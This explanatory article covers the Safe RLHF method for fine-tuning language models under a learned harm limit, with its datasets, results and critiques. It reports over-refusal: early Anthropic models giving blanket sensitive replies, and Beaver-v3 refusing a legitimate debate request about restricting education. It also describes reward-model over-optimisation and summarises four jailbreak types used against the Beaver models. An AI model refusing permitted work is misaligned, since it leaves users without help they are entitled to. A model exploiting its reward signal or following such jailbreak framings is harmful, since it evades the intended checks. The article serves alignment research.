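# Peking University's Safe RLHF paper at ICLR 2024

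## Before the paper: one preference score for two aims (2022 to mid-2023)

Safe RLHF is a method for fine-tuning language models that maximises the usefulness of a model's answers while keeping their average harm below a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced it in *Safe RLHF* in October 2023, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the paper as a spotlight poster for 2024. The arXiv preprint names the first author as Josef Dai and the proceedings version as Juntao Dai, with the same e-mail address in both.

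Safe RLHF modifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that score highly based on people's recorded preferences.

### Standard RLHF

The Peking group compared its method with OpenAI's version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

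Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers write good answers to prompts (OpenAI had about 13,000 prompts for this stage), and the model learns to imitate them.

Next the labellers compare answers. At OpenAI they ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a judgement of which ranks higher. A second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give every response a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

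P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. In the second case, the update lowers A's score and raises B's.

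Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. This means a reward has no natural zero, and no particular score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. That is enough for ranking answers, but not for enforcing a safety limit, which needs a fixed line between safe and unsafe.

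The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the model in small, bounded steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces the score:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π₀ is the probability under the supervised model it started from, and β is a fixed weight. If response A, which has a score of 2, has become ten times as probable as at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 and A's total reward is 1.77. The penalty is called the "KL penalty" because the average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

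The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and PPO will exploit its mistakes. Bai, Jones and colleagues measured this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then used PPO to train a language model on the first reward model's scores, and checked those scores against the second's. The two sets of scores matched closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores rose above the second's, a sign that the language model was scoring higher without getting better.

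### Two aims in one number

Helpfulness is how well a response does what the prompt asks, regardless of harm, and harmlessness is how free it is of harm, regardless of usefulness. The two rarely conflict for a recipe or a summary, but they conflict sharply in the Peking group's example of a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. The group's conference slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024) label a response that declines "Safe but Helpless" and one that starts explaining how to plan it "Unsafe but Helpful".

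A labeller who can make only one choice has to decide privately how much weight to give each quality. If half the labellers choose the refusal and half choose the plan, the Bradley–Terry formula fits equal scores to both, just as it would for two equally good responses. If seven in ten choose the refusal, the fitted gap is 0.85, which reflects both how dangerous the plan was and how much these labellers minded. Nobody can separate those two factors afterwards, and changing the weight given to each quality requires new labels.

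Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem. They had labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A better arrangement would require design decisions that they left to future work.

Anthropic's April 2022 paper was the one that studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness directly. Bai and colleagues gathered two datasets. For the first, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response. The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

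A reward model trained on only one of these sets did far worse than chance on the other, which means that the two kinds of judgement conflicted and were not merely unrelated.

Anthropic nonetheless trained one reward model on both sets, with one score. Many of the early models trained with it gave the same exaggerated reply to anything faintly sensitive, for example recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought the cause was clearly that refusing is much easier to learn than being useful. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and learning to give it takes little more than learning to spot a harmful request. So training overshot on harmlessness while helpfulness lagged.

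The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this worse. Because crowdworkers always chose the more harmful response, conversations became more harmful as they went on, and past the first turn the data had no examples of a very good reply to a bad request. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

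The same paper provides evidence that the conflict eases with scale. When Anthropic raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. A large enough model can apparently learn to distinguish the two kinds of request and score each accordingly. Even so, somebody has to choose the mixture of data by hand before training starts. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) then kept human feedback for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness.

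### Constrained reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues remarked in passing that in many cases "harmlessness acts as a constraint on helpfulness". A branch of reinforcement learning already dealt with such constraints. Constrained reinforcement learning, also called safe reinforcement learning, measures cost separately from reward. It looks for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that has the highest expected reward while keeping the expected total of each cost at or below a set limit. A designer of a self-driving car can then cap the expected number of collisions directly, without first deciding how many minutes saved are worth one crash. The Peking group, which publishes its code as PKU Alignment, came to language models from this field. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), released in May 2023, is a toolkit with dozens of such algorithms, and six of the eight Safe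 RLHF authors worked on it. It includes PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier), and CUP, an algorithm that several members of the group had helped to design in 2022. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for the field, followed in October 2023.

### BeaverTails

A program can count collisions in a simulator but can't measure the harm in a paragraph of text, so limiting that harm first required people to label it. The group opened its Safe RLHF code repository on 15 May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safe RLHF* entry, and published the dataset, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), that summer. Anthropic's crowdworkers had judged helpfulness in some conversations and harm in others, whereas every compared pair of responses in *BeaverTails* has a separate ranking for each.

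For the first version, dated 10 July 2023, Ji and colleagues had labelled 30,207 question-answer pairs, drawn from 7,774 prompts, and collected 30,144 comparisons on each criterion. The final version has 361,903 comparisons on each criterion and 333,963 labels on 99,734 distinct pairs, with a little over three crowdworkers labelling each pair on average. Most of the prompts were red-teaming questions from an earlier Anthropic dataset. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model that readily gave both safe and unsafe replies.

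More than 70 crowdworkers did the labelling in two stages. In the first they checked each question and answer, taken together, against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
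- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A question-and-answer pair was labelled "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of the harm categories. (A successor dataset, described by Ji, Hong and colleagues in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, uses 19 categories.) The pair was judged as a whole because a good answer can remove the danger from a bad question. An answer can also make a harmless question's pair unsafe, as when a model is asked whether drink-driving is illegal and replies that it is, but please drive slowly when you do. Factual errors did not make a pair unsafe unless they touched on law, morals or personal safety, and a garbled account of a Ukrainian election is labelled safe in the guidelines.

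In the second stage, crowdworkers saw several responses to one prompt, with their safety labels, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they were told to ignore law and morality and ask whether the response got the job done, so a more detailed crime plan ranked above a vaguer one. For harmlessness, they had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one. Among safe responses, they were told to prefer one with advice, facts or legal grounds to a flat refusal. This preference partly encourages the "hostage negotiator" behavior that models could not learn from Anthropic's data.

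For the first two weeks, crowdworkers labelled safety and ranked the responses in a single pass. They disagreed over what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, particularly on marijuana legalisation and gun control, and this made a large portion of the rankings unusable. The group then split the work into two stages. Breaking the safety judgement into 14 narrower checks raised agreement in quality-control tests by about 15%, but the rankings remained noisy. In the final dataset, crowdworkers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, but only 62.39% of the time on which response was more helpful and 60.91% on which was less harmful.

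Ji and colleagues then tested the data in an early run of Safe RLHF. Using the smaller release, they trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels, then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with PPO-Lagrangian. On held-out data, the reward model identified the more helpful response 78.13% of the time. The cost model identified the more harmful one 74.37% of the time and correctly classified 95.62% of responses as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning raised Alpaca's rewards and lowered its costs, but this was close to guaranteed because the scores came from the same reward and cost models used to fine-tune it.

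The final version of *BeaverTails* includes a more informative comparison. GPT-4 judged answers from five fine-tuned models against those of the original Alpaca-7B, and the figures show how often it preferred the fine-tuned model's answer.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, cost = highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
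| PPO-Lagrangian, cost = mean of 14 harm classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| PPO on one combined preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| PPO on Anthropic's data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The combined-preference row is the closest to a test of one score against two, and Safe RLHF beats it by about 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. But that baseline also used a different training algorithm, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the separate labels. The two classifier rows keep PPO-Lagrangian and replace only the cost model. The large drop in harmlessness suggests that rankings of how harmful a response is contain information that category labels lack. Ji and colleagues noticed that the model trained on Anthropic's data often declined to answer or gave too little detail. The Safe RLHF model still helped with some harmful requests, depending largely on how much randomness the sampling settings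 allowed.

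## The method, step by step (October 2023)

Safe RLHF keeps the three stages of OpenAI's RLHF but changes the last two. Dai and colleagues trained two scoring models instead of one, then ran reinforcement learning under a limit on cost. They went through the cycle three times, collecting new data each time and producing the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

### Recording two judgements

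In the group's serial-killer example, a crowdworker who follows the guidelines labels the refusal safe and the compliant answer unsafe, then ranks the compliant answer higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness. The slides by Dai and colleagues show how this pair enters the two datasets:

| Dataset | Listed first | Listed second | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Compliant answer | Refusal | None |
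| Harmlessness | Compliant answer | Refusal | +1 (compliant answer), −1 (refusal) |

The order is the same in both rows because the harmlessness dataset lists the more harmful response first. A model trained on it learns to give harmful responses high scores, which can then serve as costs.

Each response gets its own label, so a pair can also contain two safe responses or two unsafe ones. If both answers to a question about burglary are usable plans, both get the unsafe label, +1, and the ranking records which plan is more harmful.

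### The cost model

The reward model learns from the helpfulness dataset exactly as in standard RLHF. The cost model also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but rankings alone leave it without a zero. Dai and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss that use the safety labels:

loss = −log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(s_h · C(h)) − log σ(s_l · C(l))

Here C is the cost, h is the more harmful response, l is the less harmful one, and s is a response's safety label, +1 or −1.

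If the model gives the compliant answer a cost of +2 and the refusal a cost of −1, the ranking term is 0.05, the label term for the compliant answer is 0.13 and the label term for the refusal is 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the gap at 3, so the ranking term is still 0.05. But the refusal now has a cost of +2, which marks it as harmful, so its label term rises to 2.13 and the total to about 2.18. Training pushes the costs back down until safe responses fall below zero and unsafe ones stay above it.

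The label terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons, each between a labeled response and a hypothetical borderline response with a cost of zero. An unsafe response should rank as more harmful than the borderline one, which has probability σ(C − 0), or σ(C). A safe response should rank as less harmful, which has probability σ(0 − C), or σ(−C). Both are σ(s · C), the expression in the loss.

A cost, unlike a reward, can therefore be converted into an estimated probability that the response is harmful. A cost of +2 means about an 88% chance, and a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance. Zero also marks the line between harmless and harmful for every prompt, which matters because the method later averages costs across prompts. Helpfulness rankings only compare answers to the same prompt, so they can't establish whether a reward of 2 on one question is as good as a reward of 2 on another.

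Both scoring models start from LLaMA-7B, the Meta model underlying Alpaca-7B, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. From the second round on, the group added a small penalty on the square of each score to stabilise training.

### From every response to the average

With a zero in place, Dai and colleagues could write down what they wanted:

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

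R is the reward. Under this rule, the model may refuse the would-be serial killer's request but may never comply with it, no matter how high the reward model scores the answer for helpfulness.

The group did not train on this objective, because guaranteeing the safety of every potential response "is not straightforward using RL methods". Reinforcement learning works from a sample of responses, which is enough to estimate an average but reveals little about rare responses that the sample misses. Language models also give every possible string of words at least a tiny probability, so no model could meet the requirement that every response be safe, taken literally.

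The group replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to (average of C(y, x)) + d ≤ 0

The margin d is chosen by hand, and the average cost must be at or below −d. Dai and colleagues describe it in their slides as a way to "overshoot the constraint". They set d to 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two, so the limit on average cost went from 0 to −3.

If nine responses have a cost of −4 and a tenth has a cost of +20, the average cost is −1.6. With d at 0, the batch passes even though it contains an extremely harmful response. With d at 3, it fails by 1.4.

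The margin helps, but it can't restore the original guarantee. The batch would pass at d = 3 if the harmful response fell from +20 to +6, which is still harmful. It would also pass if that response stayed at +20 and the nine safe ones fell to about −5.6. The margin also doesn't determine what share of responses are harmful. A batch with six responses at +1 and four at −10 averages −3.4, so it passes even though most of its responses are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* later named this problem "safety compensation".

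The relaxed rule still penalises the response at +20 more than any other, so training pushes the model strongly towards producing it less often. But it no longer guarantees anything about a particular answer or prompt. Whether the model meets the limit also depends on which prompts go into the average. Adding harmless questions lowers the average cost without making the model safer, and the group changed its mix of prompts at the start of each round.

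### The Lagrange multiplier

PPO maximises a single number and has no built-in way to obey a limit. The Lagrangian method gets around this by moving the limit into the objective:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)

θ stands for the language model's parameters, J_R for the average reward, J_C for the average cost plus d, and λ for the Lagrange multiplier.

The formula describes a game in which one player picks θ to minimise the expression and the other picks λ to maximise it. If the model breaks the limit, J_C is positive and the second player can make the expression as large as they like by raising λ, so the first player has to avoid every such model. If the model is below the limit, J_C is negative and the second player does best with λ at zero. That leaves −J_R, which the first player minimises by maximising reward. The solution is the most helpful model, by the reward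 model's scores, among those that meet the limit.

Training can't raise λ to infinity, so Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the language model with λ fixed and adjusting λ slightly.

While λ is fixed, the language model in effect maximises R − λC. Suppose the reward model scores the compliant answer 4 and the refusal 1, and their costs are +2 and −1 as before.

| λ | Compliant answer | Refusal |
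|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

λ sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. At λ = 0 training favours the compliant answer, at 1 it favours neither, and at 2 it favours the refusal. Reward shaping, the baseline the group compared against, fixes λ before training, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts it during training based on the measured cost.

### One training step

The model first writes two responses to each prompt in the batch. The reward model and cost model then score each complete response, and their scores apply at its last token (a word or piece of a word).

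Next comes the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. In the first round the reference is Alpaca-7B, and in later rounds it is the model from the round before, so the total drift can grow from round to round. The October 2023 version by Dai and colleagues splits the penalty in two, taking half from the reward and adding half to the cost:

adjusted reward = R − (β/2) · k

adjusted cost = C + (β/2) · k

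Here k is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become than under the reference model, and β is 0.1. The method then combines the two and divides by 1 + λ:

(adjusted reward − λ · adjusted cost) / (1 + λ) = (R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · k

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. At λ = 1 each has half the weight, and at λ = 4 cost has 80%. Without the division, a rising λ would make every update larger as well as shift weight toward cost. The PPO-Lagrangian code in OmniSafe, the group's general toolkit, has the same division, so the step isn't specific to language models.

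The right-hand side also shows why the group split the penalty. A response that has become ten times as probable has a k of about 2.3 and a penalty of 0.115, whatever λ is. If the whole penalty had gone into the reward, the division would have shrunk it as λ rose, and the model would have been freest to drift when it was breaking the safety limit. The ICLR text prints the full β in both formulas, which doubles the penalty to 0.23. Both versions list β as 0.1, so anyone reproducing the work from the text alone has to guess which penalty the group used.

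PPO uses these scores to compute advantages, which estimate how much better a choice of token turned out than expected. Dai and colleagues compute one set for reward and another for cost, then combine them with the same weights. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 10% at a time. The update also includes a term for imitating the answers in Alpaca's instruction data. OpenAI had used pretraining text for this purpose, but Dai's group had no access to LLaMA's pretraining text.

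The last part of the step updates λ:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J_C

α is a learning rate, and the group estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs. The formula is gradient ascent on λ · J_C, carried out on the logarithm of λ so that λ always stays positive. Take the batch that failed with an excess of 1.4. With λ at 1 and α at 0.04, ln λ rises by 0.056 and λ rises to about 1.06. If the average had instead been 1.4 below the limit, λ would have fallen to about 0.95.

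Dai and colleagues write that any change in harm is "rapidly reflected in the multiplier". The speed depends on the starting value of λ, because λ also appears on the right-hand side of the update. With a constant excess of 1.4 and α at 0.04, λ takes about ten updates to go from 1 to 2 but about 160 from 0.1 to 1. A model that has stayed safe long enough for λ to shrink could therefore become harmful for some time before the penalty grows large enough to correct it.

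The group changed several settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating Alpaca's data | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Safe RLHF thus replaces one hand-picked number, the fixed weight on cost, with others. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to these algorithms, warns that they are sensitive to such choices. A starting λ or learning rate that is too high can leave the agent with little reward, and one that is too low can let it break the limit. The margin d is at least easier to reason about than a fixed weight, because it is measured in units of cost, which has a meaningful zero.

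### A concurrent paper and the claim to be first

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues also used Lagrange multipliers in RLHF, but to control over-optimisation, in which reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. In their ICLR 2024 paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, they studied models trained on several reward scores at once. For each score, they looked for the "proxy point", the value past which a higher score is associated with worse text. They then used constraints to make each score reach its proxy point and stop there.

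In Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful version, the main training objective is to keep the language model close to the original model, and every score has to equal its target. The multipliers range from −1 to 1, so a score that overshoots its target gets a negative weight and training pushes it back down. They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by having it continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The constrained version did better than PPO with fixed weights, but it did worse when the targets were set 10% above or below the proxy points. The researchers judged performance by an average of automatic text measures, so the result doesn't establish that people would prefer the constrained version's replies.

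Dai and colleagues dealt with over-optimisation by choosing among models from different points in the same training run, rather than by capping the reward. They used a small human evaluation and automatic scores to pick a model that had trained enough but not too much.

The two methods share a theoretical weakness. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that alternating updates of this kind don't guarantee that the final model and multipliers converge to the solution. Even under favourable assumptions, the guarantee covers only their averages over training. Developers therefore have to measure whether a finished model meets its safety limit.

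Dai and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, Safe RLHF is "the first integration of Safe RL and the RLHF framework", and they kept the claim in the ICLR version. Judging by the preprint dates, the claim is wrong, because Moskovitz and colleagues submitted theirs on 6 October 2023 and the Safe RLHF paper was submitted on 19 October. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the earlier paper's approach in similar terms, as using safe reinforcement learning to solve a constraint in RLHF.

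The Peking group's README, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, dates the release of the Beaver models, with their reward and cost models, to 10 July 2023. The first version of *BeaverTails*, from the same day, already described fine-tuning with PPO-Lagrangian. So the group was using the method publicly almost three months before the other preprint appeared.

The broad idea was older than both papers. Moskovitz and colleagues note that since 2019, RLHF systems had automatically raised the weight on the KL penalty when the model drifted past a target and lowered it otherwise. They also note that this weight behaves like a Lagrange multiplier. The Peking group has a stronger claim to being the first to use constrained reinforcement learning to limit a language model's harm, with a cost learned from human judgements.

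## Results, the ICLR spotlight and the released data (October 2023 to June 2024)

### Three rounds of data

At the start of each round, the latest model answered a new mix of prompts and crowdworkers judged the answers. The group then trained a new reward model, cost model and language model on those judgements. "Solved" prompts are apparently those the current model already handled safely. Dai and colleagues' counts of prompts and preference pairs are below.

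| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts, solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts, unsolved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-teaming prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| **Preference pairs** | **31,335** | **30,523** | **33,300** |
| Both responses safe | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| One safe, one unsafe | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
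| Both responses unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

Each prompt had three to six different responses, and each response was paired with every other, so a prompt with six responses produced 15 pairs.

The share of pairs with two unsafe responses fell from 44% to 6%, which is good evidence that the models were getting safer. The drop also left the cost model with fewer harmful examples to learn from. Its accuracy at classifying responses as safe or unsafe was 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. By the third round, about 88.5% of the responses in the pairs were safe. If the test set had the same mix, labeling every response safe would have been more accurate than using the cost model.

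The first round used published prompts, mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming data. As the models learned to handle these, the researchers started writing their own attacks, before the second and third rounds. They sorted the successful ones into four types:

- **Partial harm:** the model refuses but gives harmful information anyway. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined, discussed some options and declined again.
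- **Assumed scenarios:** the prompt asks the model to play a role, such as someone with a prejudice against Muslims.
- **One-sided analysis:** the prompt asks for the advantages of something harmful.
- **Embedded commands:** the prompt hides the request inside another task. Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official.

Dai and colleagues saw the first type as an intermediate stage in a model becoming both more helpful and less harmful. They attributed the other three to language models' general tendency to follow instructions.

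A local annotation firm supplied the crowdworkers. About 200 people applied, and the researchers kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of their answers on a test. The researchers then rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and required 90% agreement before accepting it. Each round took about two weeks of labelling, a week of quality control, and then 10 to 20 hours of training on a server with eight GPUs. The labels cost about $70,000 in total and the training equipment about $120,000.

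### Beaver-v3 against Alpaca-7B

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts to be harmful. For Beaver-v3 the figure was 2.45%.

To find out whether the model had also become more useful, the group compared models in pairs and converted the results into Elo scores. Elo is a rating system devised for chess, in which the gap between two players' scores gives the chance that one beats the other:

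P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

Evaluators read two models' responses to the same prompt and chose the better one on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues fitted Elo scores to the win rates and set Alpaca-7B's score to 1,000. The table shows how far Beaver-v3 scored above Alpaca-7B and the win rates that the usual Elo formula implies. That formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of reward.

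| Judge | Helpfulness | Implied win rate | Harmlessness | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +363.86 | 89% | +237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | 80% | +268.31 | 82% |

Dai and colleagues call the human and GPT-4 judgements "almost consistent". Humans and GPT-4 both rated Beaver-v3 better on helpfulness and harmlessness, but the helpfulness gain was about 119 points larger in the human ratings. GPT-4's instructions also mixed these two qualities, which the method is supposed to separate. When judging harmlessness, GPT-4 had to look for "more helpful information" in responses that were already safe.

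The group also scored all four models with a single reward model and a single cost model, both trained on data from every round. The first round mainly lowered costs, and the second further reduced harmful responses. The third mostly raised rewards, while most responses stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues credit this last change to the adaptive λ, which puts less weight on cost once a model meets its safety limit. This fits the method's design, but the third round also had different prompts, a longer training schedule and less weight on imitating Alpaca's data.

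The 2.45% figure is hard to compare with results for other models because the group built its own evaluation set. The set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, published prompts left out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The red-teaming prompts came from attacks on Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, and Beaver-v3's training data included other prompts from the same attacks. The evaluation therefore partly measures resistance to attacks similar to those in Beaver-v3's training data, and it may make Beaver-v3 look better relative to its predecessors than new attacks would.

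Every test was also a single question and answer, so none covered a user who works towards a harmful request over several turns. Alpaca-7B was an easy model to improve, with much more to gain than a model that already refuses most harmful requests. The group chose it partly because its mix of safe and unsafe answers made progress easier to see.

### Refusals

Dai and colleagues wanted a model that was "helpful, safe, and willing to respond", but they did not measure how often the Beaver models refused harmless requests in either the main experiments or the appendices. The helpfulness scores make blanket refusal unlikely. However, they come from an evaluation set built largely around harm, so they are weak evidence of how the models would handle a harmless question that mentions something dangerous, such as a chemistry student's question about poison.

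One of the group's examples suggests that this was a real problem. When a researcher asked Beaver-v2 to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, it mentioned less crowded schools and less pressure on teachers, and the group counted this as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused the same request and argued for wider access instead. Restricting education may be a bad idea, but a student preparing for a debate could reasonably ask for the arguments in its favour.

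### Which parts of the method mattered

To test the separate labels, the group had crowdworkers compare the first round's responses again, giving one overall preference. They agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The improvement from separate judgements is sizeable, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The researchers' approval rate in spot checks also fell, from at least 90% with separate judgements to below 80% with a single one.

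The agreement figures are less convincing when compared with those from *BeaverTails*. Crowdworkers also gave separate rankings for that much larger dataset, but their agreement rate was about as low as the rate for the single preference in *Safe RLHF*. Separate questions may still be clearer, but how much they help seems to depend on the data and the people labelling it.

The group then trained a model on the single preferences with ordinary PPO. Based on win rates judged by GPT-4, this model became much more helpful than Alpaca-7B but improved far less on harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model. As in *BeaverTails*, the comparison with Safe RLHF changes the training algorithm as well as the labels.

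Dai and colleagues tested the adaptive λ more fairly by keeping the separate reward and cost models and fixing the weight on cost. They trained this reward-shaping baseline at seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF still did better.

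This shows that Safe RLHF beat the fixed weights the group tried, but not that it would beat every fixed weight. Once λ settles, Safe RLHF also maximises reward minus a nearly constant multiple of cost, so a fixed weight of 3, which the group didn't test, might do just as well. The practical advantage of Safe RLHF is that it searches for the weight during one training run, whereas reward shaping needs a new run for each weight tried.

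Safe RLHF divides its combined score by 1 + λ, but the paper's reward-shaping formula does not. At a weight of 100, the cost term is therefore so large that the KL penalty hardly matters, and the model can drift much further from Alpaca-7B. This drift may also have caused some of the damage at the highest weights.

Two more tests concerned the cost model. In one, the group dropped the harm rankings and used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less, as it had with the harm classifiers in *BeaverTails*. With rankings, training can still reduce harm when every response to a prompt is unsafe.

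The conference version added the opposite test, a cost model trained on rankings alone:

| Cost model trained on | Accuracy on rankings | Accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and safety labels | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Rankings only | 69.5% | 55.4% |

The results in the second column were bound to suffer, since rankings alone don't set a zero point between safe and unsafe responses. Dai and colleagues found that moving the threshold would not have helped, because the costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped almost completely. The first round's data suggest why, since both responses were safe or both were unsafe in 85% of the pairs, so most rankings carried no information about where the threshold should be. The fall in ranking accuracy is more surprising, and it suggests that the safety labels also help the model judge which of two responses is worse.

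### The spotlight at ICLR

ICLR accepted the paper on 16 January 2024, and the group presented it in Vienna that May. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 statistics*, a tally of review data, lists 7,304 submissions, of which 86 became oral presentations, 367 spotlights and 1,807 ordinary posters. The paper's spotlight therefore put it in roughly the top 6% of submissions. Spotlights had an average review score of 7.10, against 6.25 for ordinary posters. A fact sheet from ICLR (2025) implies a slightly lower total of 7,262 submissions for 2024, which barely changes the percentages.

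Dai and colleagues argued in their slides that safety is naturally a constraint, that a constraint needs a threshold, and that harm rankings alone can't provide one. The new test of rankings alone gave this argument experimental support that the October preprint had lacked.

The headline results did not change between the preprint and the conference paper. The conference paper added appendices on costs and on how the group chose which stage of a training run to evaluate. The group had applied the same selection process to every method it compared, which addresses an obvious concern about the baselines. In the preprint, Dai and colleagues stated under the relevant charts that GPT-4 had judged the comparisons with other methods, but they left this useful detail out of the conference captions.

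The group released with the conference paper its code, the preference data from all three rounds, the evaluation prompts and the data behind the comparisons, so other researchers could check the results or train on the same preference data.

### PKU-SafeRLHF

On 13 June 2024 the group released version 1.0 of its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, according to the project history on Ecosyste.ms. It replaced an earlier beta version. Ji and colleagues report that the dataset contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 preference pairs. The preference pairs have both separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and a single overall preference, so researchers can compare the two approaches on the same responses. The licence forbids commercial use.

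Language models wrote most of the prompts. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the group had trained on Alpaca's instruction data wrote 63.6% of them, and a model without safety training wrote another 14%. For each harm category, the group gave the first model guidelines and examples and asked for prompts of increasing severity. Three smaller models, based on the first three generations of Llama, wrote the responses. A team of 28 full-time workers labelled the data together with an AI system. Ji and colleagues credit this arrangement with making the labels more consistent than those in *BeaverTails*.

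Ji and colleagues expanded the 14 harm categories to 19:

- **Crime and security:** national security, public order, economic crime, white-collar crime, cybercrime, human trafficking, drugs
- **Harm to people:** violence, physical harm, psychological harm, mental manipulation, insults, discrimination, privacy violation, sexual content
- **Other harm:** public health, copyright, environmental damage, animal abuse

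(The three headings are added here for readability.) The new list lacks the separate categories that *BeaverTails* had for controversial topics, misinformation, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. Some categories overlap, especially economic and white-collar crime, whose labels have a correlation of 0.55.

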